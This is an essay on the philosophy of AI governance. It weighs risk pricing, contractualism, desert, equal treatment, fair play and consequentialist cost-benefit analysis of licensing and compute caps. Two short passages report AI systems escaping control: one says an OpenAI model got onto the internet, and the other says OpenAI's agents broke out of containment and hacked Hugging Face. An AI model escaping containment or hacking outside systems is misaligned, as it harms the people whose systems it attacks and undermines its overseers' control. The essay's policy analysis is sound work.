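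The probability is the weakest part of the calculation. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out that people almost never know exact probabilities outside textbook cases such as dice and coins. He adds that for the public, the main danger may be that the experts are wrong. Suppose the company's experts put the risk at 0.01%, for a price of $800 billion, but there is a 1% chance that they have misunderstood the model and the true risk is 10%. The overall risk is then about 0.11%, and the price rises to about $8.8 trillion. Most of that price comes from the chance that the experts are mistaken, which is especially hard to estimate.

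One of Soares's readers, sympathetic to libertarianism, objected that the price punishes people for harm they are only expected to cause, and that a lawmaker could abuse the power to set it. Another calculated that, if the world is worth twenty years of its economic output, anyone with a 1 in 25 million chance of destroying it would owe about $1 million a year. Soares agreed that the proposal was underspecified, but said he meant only to show that uncovered risks are a kind of theft and that, when everyone would die, payment has to come beforehand.

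Consent is a deeper problem. A person with no savings might take $1,000 for a 0.1% chance of death, while a rich person might refuse. One reader said that if he had $50 million, he wouldn't accept a 16% chance of dying for any sum. If everyone has to agree, one refusal blocks the model, however much money is offered. If a court sets the price and people have to accept it, they are no longer trading, and Nozick's objections to crossing people's boundaries and compensating them apply again. Young children can't consent in either case.

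The price should also take account of benefits. A patient whom the model might cure could accept the risk for nothing, or even pay to have the model sooner. Soares would let companies pay partly with a share of what their technology earns. But a reader objected that a company planning to keep 10% of the universe could offer to keep 9% instead and carry on as before. Soares had already noted that the company doesn't really own the future it would be giving away.

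Despite all this, Soares supports a worldwide halt to AI development, enforced by states. He would prefer a world in which people refused to trade with companies that hadn't paid, so that nobody needed to use force. No such system exists, but states do, and they have sometimes cooperated, as on nuclear weapons. He turned to states as a last resort after years of technical research that he considers unsuccessful, and he doesn't expect them to succeed either. A halt would also be cruder than a price, because a developer with a very safe model could pay the price but would have to wait for the halt to end.

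### Judging a risk before or after

Since billions of people can't all consent, some philosophers ask what they could reasonably accept. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject for reasons of her own. On this view, small complaints from many people don't add up, so it is wrong to let one person die to spare any number of others a headache. Lenman (2008), in *Contractualism and risk imposition*, thought that this theory seemed well suited to explain why people can accept a risk of harms that nobody may directly inflict on them. A town might accept trucks on its roads, but not a driver who runs someone over to save time. But Lenman found it difficult to say what makes a harm direct, and hard to justify giving so much weight to whether our developer intends deaths or only foresees that they might happen.

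Contractualists also disagree about when to compare complaints. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the dispute with a case from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they get one of these vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyzes one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of complete health and a 0.1% chance of death.
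- Vaccine 3 keeps 999,000 children healthy but is certain to fail for 1,000 others, whose names are known.

On the ex post view, which is based on the complaints of those who end up harmed, choosing Vaccine 2 is wrong. Some child will almost certainly die, and that child will have a stronger complaint than any child with a paralyzed leg. On Frick's ex ante view, which is based on each person's prospects beforehand, Vaccine 2 is the best choice. Suppose full health is worth 10, life with a paralyzed leg 8 and death 0. Vaccine 1 gives each child 8, while Vaccine 2 gives each child an expected 9.99. Anyone who cared only about one child would choose Vaccine 2 for her, whichever child it was. On both views, Vaccine 1 is better than Vaccine 3. Scanlon originally held the ex post view but later changed his position and credited Frick.

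Rüger thinks Frick's view gives too much importance to ignorance. A villain has put twenty-six hostages in boxes and will either shoot one dead or injure the other twenty-five, leaving each of those at 9.5 out of 10. If the boxes are glass and you can see that Zeta is the one he would kill, you should save her on both views. But if the boxes are opaque, letting him kill the unknown hostage gives each an expected 9.62, while letting him injure the others gives each 9.52. On Frick's view, you should now let the hostage die, although the only change is that you can't see who it is.

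The ex ante view is permissive about AI when everyone gains. If a model raises everyone's chance of dying by 0.1 percentage points but its medicines lower it by 0.2, each person has reason to accept the model. This holds whether the deaths would come one at a time or all at once. The ex post view is easier to apply to scattered deaths, such as those from bad medical advice to a billion users, because somebody will almost certainly die. A model with a 0.1% chance of killing everyone will most likely kill nobody, so the ex post view needs a further rule for cases where there will probably be no victims.

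People's prospects also differ. Suppose the medicines would lower a seriously ill patient's chance of dying by 10 percentage points but a healthy person's by only 0.05, while the model adds 0.1 to both. Release would then lower the patient's overall risk by 9.9 points and raise the healthy person's by 0.05. Frick's view favors the patient, and therefore release, however many healthy people there are. With 1,000 patients and 8 billion healthy people, release would lead on average to 99 fewer deaths among the patients and 4 million more among the healthy. To avoid this result, a contractualist would have to add up small complaints, which the theory was meant to prevent. On the ex post view, a patient who dies because of the delay and a person whom the model kills have about equally strong complaints, so comparing the strength of their complaints does not settle whether to delay.

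*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view also can't explain why society owes compensation to the victims of risky but useful practices. If all that matters is that the vaccine was a good bet for each child, the parents of a child who dies have no further claim. Nozick requires payment to people whom a ban disadvantages, while Soares requires payment to people whom the risk endangers.

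### A fair exchange of risks

The legal philosopher Charles Fried thought people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death, such as the risk from driving past each other's houses. Nozick objected that a child who dies in an accident never gets to impose comparable risks on anyone.

Hansson holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Traffic can meet this condition for someone who drives, or who gets food and medical care because others do. A chemical plant that endangered only one village and supplied everyone else would not meet it, even if the benefits to society exceeded the harm.

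Frontier AI would have difficulty meeting this condition today. A developer's investors and a farmer who never uses AI might face the same chance of dying from her model, but the investors would get most of the profit and the farmer might get nothing. Cheap access to medicines developed with the model, or a share of the profits, would improve the exchange for him. He would also need protection from unusually large risks, since a fair exchange of small risks doesn't entitle anyone to take a very large one. Licensing could therefore be part of a fair system if the system also gave people like the farmer some of the benefits.

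The patient who needs the delayed medicine is in a different position because the agency did not cause her disease, so it is not obvious that Hansson's right protects her. But the agency is stopping a developer who might have helped her, which is more than failing to help. A man who holds up an ambulance isn't excused because he didn't cause the heart attack, though he may have a good excuse if the bridge ahead is about to collapse.

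## Desert and equal treatment in allotting licenses, compute and penalties

Developers often ask for things because of what they have done, whereas a farmer who shares the risks of AI can ask for a share of its benefits without having earned them. A company that has spent years on safety may feel it deserves a license, and one that bought chips before its rivals may feel it earned those chips. Other developers ask only for the same treatment as everyone else, for example when officials reject their application a week after approving a similar model.

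### The parts of a desert claim

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in "Justice and Personal Desert" (1963) that a claim of desert has to specify who deserves something, what they deserve and on what basis. A student, for example, deserves a high grade because she wrote an excellent paper. Someone who says that AI companies deserve strict regulation has named the companies and the treatment but not the basis, and nobody can assess the claim until that person gives one.

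The basis has to be a fact about the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* points out that this requirement excludes very little. It is a fact about an innocent man that punishing him would deter criminals, but he doesn't deserve punishment for it. Some philosophers therefore add that people must be responsible for the basis. Our developer can use the same argument. Refusing her a license may make the public safer, but only because some stranger wants a weapon, and she isn't responsible for what he wants. But the added requirement doesn't suit every kind of desert. Diners who get food poisoning from a careless restaurant deserve compensation, even though they did nothing to cause the poisoning.

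On another widely held view, nobody can deserve something before the basis for deserving it exists, so it would be wrong to punish a man today for a crime he will commit next year. One reply is that he is already someone who will commit it. That reply wouldn't help a licensing agency, which knows only that some developer's model may do harm, not which developer's. The agency may still be right to refuse a developer a license, just as a hospital may be right to isolate a patient who might be infectious, but it can't claim that she deserves the refusal.

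Desert also differs from entitlement, which comes from the rules of an actual institution. If a rich man leaves everything to his cruel grandson and nothing to his kind one, the cruel grandson is entitled to the money even though the kind one may deserve it. Similarly, a company that meets every published condition is entitled to its license even if its executives are immoral, while a careful developer who misses the filing deadline may deserve a license without being entitled to one.

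### Whether desert comes before the rules

If people can deserve things that no rule gives them, we can use desert to criticize the rules. If they deserve only what the rules promise, we can use desert to show that an official broke the rules, but not that the rules are bad. The simplest version of the second view is hard to believe, because it implies that strong people deserved to work in the fields when the rules of slavery required it, and they plainly did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Desert* finds a few passages in *A Theory of Justice* that suggest something like this view, but Rawls's considered position is that people have claims under institutions that are already just.

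Rawls calls the claims people acquire by meeting an institution's published rules legitimate expectations. If a just state promises a license to everyone who passes a published test, it wrongs an applicant who passes and gets nothing. But her complaint is no reason to prefer that test to another. Citizens have to choose the test using principles of justice, which Rawls doesn't base on desert. He observes that people's pay, unlike their moral worth, depends on how many others have the same skills. He also thinks that talent, and even the willingness to make an effort, depend heavily on family and luck.

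Rawls treats punishment differently. The criminal law enforces duties that people have anyway, such as the duty not to injure others, so those who break it are normally at fault. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler defended this difference in "Justice and Desert in Liberal Theory" (2000). He argued that nobody can tell whether one person's economic share is just without looking at everyone else's, because people draw on the same resources and the value of each person's work depends on what others do. A claim of desert, by contrast, rests on facts about one person, so it is better suited to punishment, where whether a robber deserves prison doesn't depend on how much prison other people get.

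Jeffrey Moriarty argued in "Against the Asymmetry of Desert" (2003) that the popular reasons for leaving desert out of distribution do not justify keeping it in punishment. If a hard worker deserves no credit because her upbringing made her diligent, a violent man can use his upbringing as an excuse. If officials can't measure how hard somebody tried, they will also struggle to measure how malicious somebody was.

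This is a strong objection to Rawls's argument from luck. It is weaker against Scheffler's, which depends on how people's shares affect one another. Punishment can affect other people's shares, because prisons use money that could go to schools. But giving one developer 10,000 chips from a fixed supply leaves 10,000 fewer for the others, while fining her $1 million doesn't limit what the others can be fined.

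On Scheffler's reasoning, whether officials can judge each license applicant alone could depend on whether the number of licenses is limited. If an agency licenses everyone who passes a test, approving one developer takes nothing from another, so officials can judge each applicant alone. If a treaty allows only five large training runs a year, officials can't decide that a developer should get one from its good record alone. They also have to consider the other applicants and what the public needs.

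### Rewards for a good safety record

Suppose an agency can license only one of two developers, a company that has released safe models for five years and a newcomer. What people deserve should fit what they did, so permission to do something new and dangerous is an odd reward for past care, even if the company seems to deserve the license more. A surgeon deserves gratitude for twenty years of successful heart operations, but they don't qualify her to operate on brains.

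The newcomer may deserve something too. If an athlete trains for years and the organizers cancel the competition, many people would feel she deserved a chance to compete, though no rule promised her one. If only companies with good records could get licenses, no newcomer could earn a record. Letting newcomers start with smaller models would give them a chance to earn one.

An incentive-based rule would reward a good record only if the reward made developers more careful. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick described a similar utilitarian view of desert, on which people deserve a reward when it will encourage them and others to do similar services. In most cases this rule agrees with one that rewards past care for its own sake, because quicker approval for careful companies both recognizes care and encourages it.

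Desert and incentives can justify different penalties for a company that has been careless and could hide it. Suppose reporting an accident would cost the company $50 million in delayed licenses. If it keeps quiet, there is a 20% chance that inspectors will find out and fine it $100 million, so its expected loss is $20 million. It will probably keep quiet. An incentive-based rule would cut the cost of reporting to below $20 million, which means waiving most of the penalty. Someone who believes in desert would give the company credit for honesty but might find that too lenient.

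Motives can also affect what a company deserves. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Amodei also wrote that responsible practices attract recruits, which leads other companies to copy them. If a precaution benefits a company in this way, some people will think the company deserves less credit for it. Motive is irrelevant to an incentive-based rule, but such a rule wouldn't reward precautions that companies would take anyway.

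### The same burden for careful and careless developers

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Larsen and Dean proposed limiting the share of computing power that AI companies spend on making models more capable. They roughly estimated that a 15% cap would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year. A flat cap would restrict a company with excellent safeguards as much as one with poor safeguards, which is unfair to the first company if burdens should depend on fault.

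An incentive-based rule could also go easier on careful developers, because a lighter burden would encourage others to take care. But it would not exempt them from every precaution. Suppose a safety test costs $1 million and would prevent an accident that does $10 billion of damage. Without the test, the chance of the accident is 1% for a careless developer and 0.1% for a careful one. Testing prevents $100 million of expected damage from the careless developer and $10 million from the careful one, so both tests are well worth their cost. Desert is relevant to who should pay for them. The law could test both developers and charge the careless one the full $2 million, if officials could tell which developer was careless.

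Careful companies may want the same burden for everyone. In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after faulty network filters let one of them onto the internet. OpenAI later admitted that the pause had made it less competitive, according to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026), and it now argues for common standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind. A uniform rule ignores each company's merits, but it may still come closer to what a believer in desert wants than no rule at all, which leaves careful companies at a disadvantage.

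### Carelessness that harmed nobody

Two developers each skip a $1 million security check, leaving each with a 1 in 100 chance that thieves will steal its model and do $1 billion of damage. This happens to only one of them. Both deserve the same penalty if penalties should depend only on what people chose, but the developer whose model was stolen deserves a larger one if penalties should also depend on what happened. Feinberg's analysis doesn't settle this, because the dispute is about which facts belong in the basis for desert.

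The expected damage from skipping the check is $10 million. An incentive-based rule could charge each developer that amount or charge only the unlucky one the full $1 billion. Either rule would make the check worth doing for a company that could pay. But, as in Ball's example, a company worth $50 million would expect to lose only $500,000 under the second rule, so it would skip the check. When the possible damage exceeds what the company is worth, good incentives therefore require penalizing careless conduct itself, which agrees with desert based on choice.

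The size of the penalty is more contentious. If inspectors catch only one careless developer in ten, the deterrence formula that the Phoenix jurors ignored raises the charge from $10 million to $100 million. A believer in desert would object that the developer's choice is no worse when the government employs few inspectors. With enough inspectors to catch half the careless developers, a $20 million charge would deter equally well, which would narrow the disagreement but not remove it.

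Reporting rules can also depend too much on harm. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. State officials said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold. Regulators need to hear about near misses to prevent the next accident, whatever penalty such incidents deserve.

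### An early lead in chips

A company that foresaw the demand for AI chips and borrowed money to buy them early took a risk that its rivals avoided. It may deserve a good profit for that, though some early buyers just had richer owners. It is harder to see how buying chips in 2023 could make a company deserve to control most of the supply in 2033, as Acme did in the earlier example.

An incentive-based rule would protect Acme's purchase of chips, because companies that expect the government to take their chips will not build data centers. It would not need to protect Acme's dominance once the investment had paid off. So a rule based on desert and one based on incentives could both let Acme keep its past profits and still require it to rent out chips on equal terms. The two differ over windfalls. A company that happened to buy its chips a month before a new regulation made them scarce did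 nothing to deserve the gain, but an incentive-based rule might still let the company keep it to avoid frightening other investors. Rawls would add that people who bought chips under just laws may legitimately expect to go on using them, or at least to get notice of a change.

A cap set as a percentage of each company's chips keeps early leads in place. If one company has a million chips and another has 100,000, a 15% cap would let them use 150,000 and 15,000 to improve their models, so the first could still use ten times as many. A cap of 15,000 chips each would remove that advantage, but it would restrict the larger company far more.

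Plan A treats a company's lead over its rivals differently from a country's. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by Scott Alexander, explains that existing companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba would keep training the models. But the United States and China would share one ceiling on the models' capabilities and raise it together, so America's lead would count for much less. The shared ceiling gives China, which is behind, a reason to sign the treaty, and has little to do with what either country deserves.

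### Cutoffs that miss like cases

Equal treatment usually means treating like cases alike. A law that applies the same cutoff to everyone can still fail to do this if the cutoff is based on something other than what makes the cases alike.

Before they introduced the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft that placed its main duties on developers that had trained the most powerful models and had over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies would have had to publish safety plans and hire auditors, and could have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Anthropic's June framework also covers only companies that develop very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or, as Baker Botts notes, spend more than $1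 billion a year on AI research.

If two companies train equally dangerous models, but one earns $510 million a year and the other $490 million, a revenue threshold between those figures requires only the first to hire auditors. A test based on revenue alone would also exempt a laboratory that sells nothing and is funded by $5 billion from investors, though Anthropic's spending test could cover it. Revenue is a fair measure of whether a company can afford an audit, but a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. That would justify a cheaper or subsidized audit for the poorer company, but hardly an exemption.

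Training compute seems more closely tied to danger, since models have generally become more capable as developers used more of it. The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed on December 4 that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train. Anthropic might still count as a covered developer because of its largest models, but a threshold is a weak guide to which models are dangerous if most of a leading company's releases that year fall below it.

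Suppose one developer needs 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train a model to a certain level of ability, and another, using better methods, needs only 5 × 10^25. Their models are equally dangerous, but only the first counts as a frontier model. The companies with the best methods are often the established ones, so such mistakes may regularly favor them over newcomers.

Lowering the cutoff creates the opposite problem, because it can catch small developers whose models are harmless. On November 30, David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, criticized a proposed cutoff of 10^25 operations because it could raise costs for smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he compared this cutoff with leading models, which he associated with about 10^27 operations. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that many leading models need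 far less than that, so there may be no cutoff that covers every leading model and spares every small developer with a harmless model.

Other measures have similar faults. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss. This number shows how well a model predicts text before its later training, and a lower loss is better. It leaves out what a model learns afterward from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for solving problems. Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, which a Chinese news site reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, show the difference:

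| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure once a limit depended on it.

Some rule-makers accept such errors deliberately. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless research as capabilities work than let risky research escape a cap. They want a definition that reasonable experts can apply in the same way and that companies can't evade by renaming their projects. Someone whose harmless work falls under the cap has a complaint, but a vaguer rule would leave more to officials' judgment, and they might treat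 similar cases differently for worse reasons.

People tolerate crude cutoffs in ordinary life. A bar may refuse a sensible twenty-year-old and serve a reckless twenty-one-year-old, and few people think it should assess each customer's maturity instead. But the twenty-year-old only has to wait a year, and individual assessments would inconvenience everyone. A developer who can't train her model may lose her company, and experts can test a model, at least after training. These differences favor using a compute cutoff to decide whose models need testing, and the test results to decide which ones to stop. A California government report proposes something similar, with audits for major developers and emergency shutdowns only on compelling evidence, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Such shutdowns, like the FRONTIER Act's stop orders, can come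 too late if a model escapes before it is tested.

### Two classes of countries

Governments also treat countries differently. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, gives special status to countries that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Only the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China qualify. The other members accept inspections and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they keep the right to use nuclear technology peacefully, and every member promises to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament.

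Building nuclear weapons early doesn't make a state deserve to keep them. India, which tested its first device in 1974 and never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, has long objected to the treaty's distinction between states that built the weapons early and all others. A defender of the treaty can answer that more nuclear powers would make war more dangerous for everyone, and that the other members joined voluntarily and may withdraw on three months' notice. But those members joined partly in exchange for a promise on disarmament, and all five nuclear-weapon states still have their weapons, so the others can complain that only they have kept the bargain.

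In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that divided the world into three tiers for buying advanced AI chips. The Trump administration rescinded it that May. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, the rule was meant to let eighteen allies in the top tier buy chips freely, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could expect automatic refusals. Most other countries were in the middle tier, including Switzerland, India and Yemen. Poland was also placed there despite being a close American ally, apparently because American officials worried about chips passing through such countries to China.

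Each middle-tier country could import the equivalent of 49,901 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027. Because the limit was the same for every country, it came to about 8,300 chips per million people in Singapore and about 34 per million in India. A limit per person would have been equally crude, since most people don't build data centers. Middle-tier companies could apply for much higher limits if they met strict security conditions, so the rule took some account of their conduct. But it still aimed to keep their countries at least a generation behind the frontier.

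One defense of the tiers was that few of these countries would ever have built leading models. CSIS answered that being unlikely to succeed is very different from being told "you are not allowed to try". Even if nobody is entitled to buy American chips, restricting sales by nationality can be unfair, just as a shop that may close whenever it likes can treat people unfairly by refusing some customers because of where they were born. Such restrictions aren't unfair if nationality is good evidence of a danger that the seller can't check in another way.

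Plan A would create two classes of countries again. The United States and China would run the system, while other countries would join as observers with little say. Observers that followed the rules would get data centers on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth from AI. This is a better bargain than the chip tiers offered, and it has an advantage over the nuclear treaty because people could use some of the benefits at once.

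Alexander calls these shares "a nice gesture" but doesn't think they are strictly necessary, since in his view no other country can do much with AI. A gesture is a weak basis for a permanent arrangement because the giver can withdraw it. If the treaty instead fixed how much computing power Brazil or India would receive, and neither large power could cut it off alone, those countries would be entitled to their shares. They would also have a better reason to accept limits they had little part in writing.

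### Fair play

A country or company that never signed an agreement may still benefit when others keep it. H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, argued in "Are There Any Natural Rights?" (1955) that when people limit their freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from others who benefit. For example, if a village saves water during a drought, a man who secretly waters his lawn wrongs his neighbors even if the well never runs dry. Rawls called this the duty of fair play. He held that it applies only if the arrangement is just and, in *A Theory of Justice*, that it binds only people who have voluntarily accepted the arrangement's benefits or used the opportunities it offers.

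Suppose ten developers agree to pause for safety tests. Each pause costs the developer that makes it 20 and, by reducing the risk of a disaster, benefits each of the ten by 5. If all of them pause, each gains 50 and pays 20, for a net gain of 30. A developer that carries on while the other nine pause gains 45 and pays nothing. If the principle of fair play applies, that developer owes it to the others to pause too.

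Nozick rejected the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagined a neighborhood where people set up a public address system and assign each resident a day to run it, playing records and telling stories. Your turn comes after others have run it for 138 days, and you have occasionally opened your window and enjoyed listening. Nozick denied that you have to give up your day, since you never agreed to take part. He compared the neighbors to someone who gives you a book and then takes your money to pay for it. He thought that, at the very least, nobody should owe a share that is a greater burden to them than the benefits are worth. A startup that would lose 60 by pausing would be 10 worse off if everyone paused than if nobody did, so under this condition it would have no duty to pause.

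The developer never asked the others to make her world safer, just as you never asked for the broadcasts. But safety is more important than entertainment, and the philosopher George Klosko argued that people can owe a contribution toward goods that everyone needs, such as national defense, even if they didn't choose to receive them. The developer may also take some benefits by choice. If she uses the other companies' shared safety tests, or advertises to their customers while they pause, she can't say they forced those benefits on her.

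Much of the restraint in 2026 was not yet a joint enterprise under shared rules. OpenAI made its September pause alone, and Anthropic separately delayed its next training run by at least six weeks, Infobae reports. Rivals who gained customers in the meantime therefore owed the two companies nothing under Hart's principle. Companies that signed the September accord with Trump have a more direct duty to keep it, because they promised to.

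An agreement can also be fair among the companies but unfair to others. In September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down and that this would hold back products the subscribers pay for. The subscribers benefit too if the slowdown prevents disasters, but if it mostly protects the companies from competition, it fails Rawls's requirement of justice and an outsider has no duty to join.

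Chinese developers have another reason to deny that they owe anything. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's warning that if democracies slow down too much, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Such projects would clearly gain from American restraint. But Amodei also wants to maximize the democracies' lead, and people don't ordinarily owe restraint to an arrangement meant to keep them behind. A treaty like Plan A, which offers China equal limits, would give the United States a much better claim to Chinese cooperation.

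Amodei thinks that only a law can make every company comply, because a voluntary commitment can fail if one company breaks it, according to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026). Fair play may not be enough to justify such a law. Hart allowed that the rules of a joint enterprise could give officials the power to enforce them, but Nozick denied that others may force someone to contribute, even if she owes a share. When a developer's own model is dangerous, the state can appeal to that danger and doesn't need the principle of fair play. The principle matters more when her model is harmless but she refuses to help pay for the inspections that protect her from other developers' models.

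## Where consequentialist and fairness-based verdicts differ

Consequentialists don't have to decide whether a developer who benefits from inspections owes a share of the cost. They ask whether making her pay has better results than leaving her alone, and they judge a whole oversight regime in the same way. When a regime is meant to prevent a catastrophe, its value is

(fall in the probability of catastrophe × loss) − running cost − expected cost of abused powers.

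A consequentialist adopts the regime with the largest value, or no regime if every value is negative.

### A license and a compute cap

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, including an agreed dollar value for the lives lost, and Congress is considering two regimes. All the figures are invented.

- A license for training large models removes 40% of whatever risk there was. It costs $100 billion in paperwork, delays and lost products. There is also a 1% chance that officials use their power to do $5 trillion of harm, for instance by shielding favored companies from competition, which adds an expected $50 billion.
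- Under a compute cap, nobody may train a model above a fixed size, and officials can shut down chips remotely to enforce the limit. This removes 60% of the risk and costs $600 billion. The power is greater, so there is a 3% chance of abuse that does $10 trillion of harm, which adds $300 billion.

The license therefore costs $150 billion in total, and the cap costs $900 billion. If the initial risk is 1%, the license lowers it by 0.4 percentage points. That reduction is worth $400 billion, so the license has a net benefit of $250 billion.

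| Initial risk | Value of the license | Value of the cap | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | −$70 billion | −$780 billion | Neither |
| 1% | $250 billion | −$300 billion | License |
| 3.75% | $1.35 trillion | $1.35 trillion | Equal |
| 5% | $1.85 trillion | $2.1 trillion | Cap |

Every percentage point of initial risk adds $400 billion to the value of the license and $600 billion to the value of the cap. The license breaks even at a risk of 0.375% and the cap at 1.5%. The cap costs $750 billion more, so its net benefit is larger than the license's only when the risk exceeds 3.75%.

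The estimated chance that officials abuse the cap, on which nobody has good data, can matter as much as the estimated risk. If that chance were 10% instead of 3%, the cap would cost $1.6 trillion in all and would be better than the license only if the risk were above 7.25%.

### The same regimes judged by fairness

Someone who treats non-coercion as a strict side constraint won't start with this calculation. If it is wrong to threaten a developer because a stranger might misuse her model, it is wrong whether the risk is 1% or 5%. The higher risk only increases the expected harm from obeying the constraint. The verdict could change if her model might escape and attack people on its own, because her case would then fall under the exception for defense.

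A strict constraint can leave room for comparing results. Ahn (2026) proposes in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* that organizations first exclude any use of AI that violates minimum rights and then compare how well the remaining uses perform. But if the license and the cap both violate the developer's rights, a rule like this excludes both before their results can be compared.

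On a threshold view, the constraint no longer applies once the expected harm is high enough, but using the same threshold for both regimes would have an odd result. If it were $1 trillion of expected damage, the cap would be permissible from a risk of about 1.7% but the license only from 2.5%, so at 2% officials could impose the cap, which is harsher, but not the license. It makes more sense to set a higher threshold for the harsher regime, say $1 trillion for the license and $3 trillion for the cap. The license then becomes permissible at 2.5% and the cap at 5%.

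With these thresholds, the two sides disagree in two ranges. Between 0.375% and 2.5%, a consequentialist adopts the license, while a defender of the threshold view leaves developers alone. Between 3.75% and 5%, the consequentialist switches to the cap, while the defender of the threshold view keeps the license.

Huemer's conditions for the lifeboat instead compare the benefits of force with its harms. Suppose the benefits must be at least five times the harms. At a risk of 5%, the license passes because it averts $2 trillion of damage for $150 billion, about thirteen times its cost. The cap fails because it averts $3 trillion for $900 billion, only about three times its cost. Two people who both think high stakes can justify coercion may therefore disagree about the cap.

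Desert counts against the cap at any level of risk, since the cap restricts careful developers as much as careless ones. A license could respect desert if it were refused only to developers who had broken safety rules, but it would then let through dangerous models from developers with clean records. Suppose this license removed 10% of the risk, while an ordinary license removed 40% at the same cost. Choosing the license that respects desert would then cost $300 billion at a risk of 1% and $1.5 trillion at 5%, although a developer refused under the ordinary license would be no more deserving of her burden at the higher risk.

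The principle of equal treatment doesn't clearly favor either compute cutoffs or decisions by licensing officials, since both can result in different treatment for equally dangerous models. Better tests of what models can do would reduce this problem under either regime, but a higher risk of catastrophe would not.

| Standard | At a risk of 1% | At a risk of 5% | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
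| Consequentialist test | License | Cap | Any of the estimates |
| Strict side constraint | Neither | Neither | Consent, or a model that is itself a threat |
| Threshold view ($1 trillion and $3 trillion) | Neither | Cap | The risk, the loss or the thresholds |
| Huemer's conditions (benefits five times the harms) | Neither | License | The risk, the loss, the costs or a milder measure |
| Desert | Only a license based on conduct | The same | The applicant's record |
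| Equal treatment | Whichever regime treats equally dangerous models alike | The same | Better tests |

The verdicts also agree in some cases. If the risk is below 0.375%, the consequentialist, like the strict defender of non-coercion, rejects both regimes. Nearly everyone would reject a license that officials gave only to their friends, some because it is unfair and others because it would stop few dangerous models.

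### What licenses cost in other occupations

Nobody has run an AI license long enough to measure its effects, but there is evidence from occupational licenses, which about one in five American workers hold. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) studied occupations that some states license and others don't. Licensing an occupation raised wages by 15% and reduced employment by 29%. Customers valued the licensed work more, but only enough to offset 80% of the price increase. Overall, licensing reduced the value that workers and customers got from the occupation by about 12%. Workers bore 70% of the loss, because higher wages covered only about 60% of what the required training cost them.

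These estimates assume that bad work harms only the customer, so they leave out the main purpose of an AI license, which is to protect strangers. Kleiner and Soltas acknowledge that harm to outsiders may justify some licenses, as in construction, where a passerby can get hurt. Their 12% figure also applies only to occupations that some states license and others don't. For those that every state licenses, such as medicine, they estimate that licensing makes people better off.

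The figure is therefore at best a rough guide to running costs. If a license destroyed the same share of an AI industry worth $1 trillion to developers and users, the loss would be $120 billion. Even at a 1% risk, the license in the example averts more than three times as much damage.

The study gives more reason to worry about who bears the burden of licensing. When a new licensing law exempts people who already work in an occupation, the burden falls on those who enter later, which may help explain why existing workers often support licensing. An AI law that exempted existing models would similarly shift the burden to newcomers. A consequentialist who added up everyone's losses would miss this unequal distribution, unless they gave extra weight to the newcomers' losses.

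### How much risk the benefits could justify

Economists have also asked how large a risk AI's benefits could justify. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagined an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but might kill everyone. In his model, society should keep using it as long as

v(c) ≤ g/δ.

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a person's yearly consumption. In the United States v(c) is about 6, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year.

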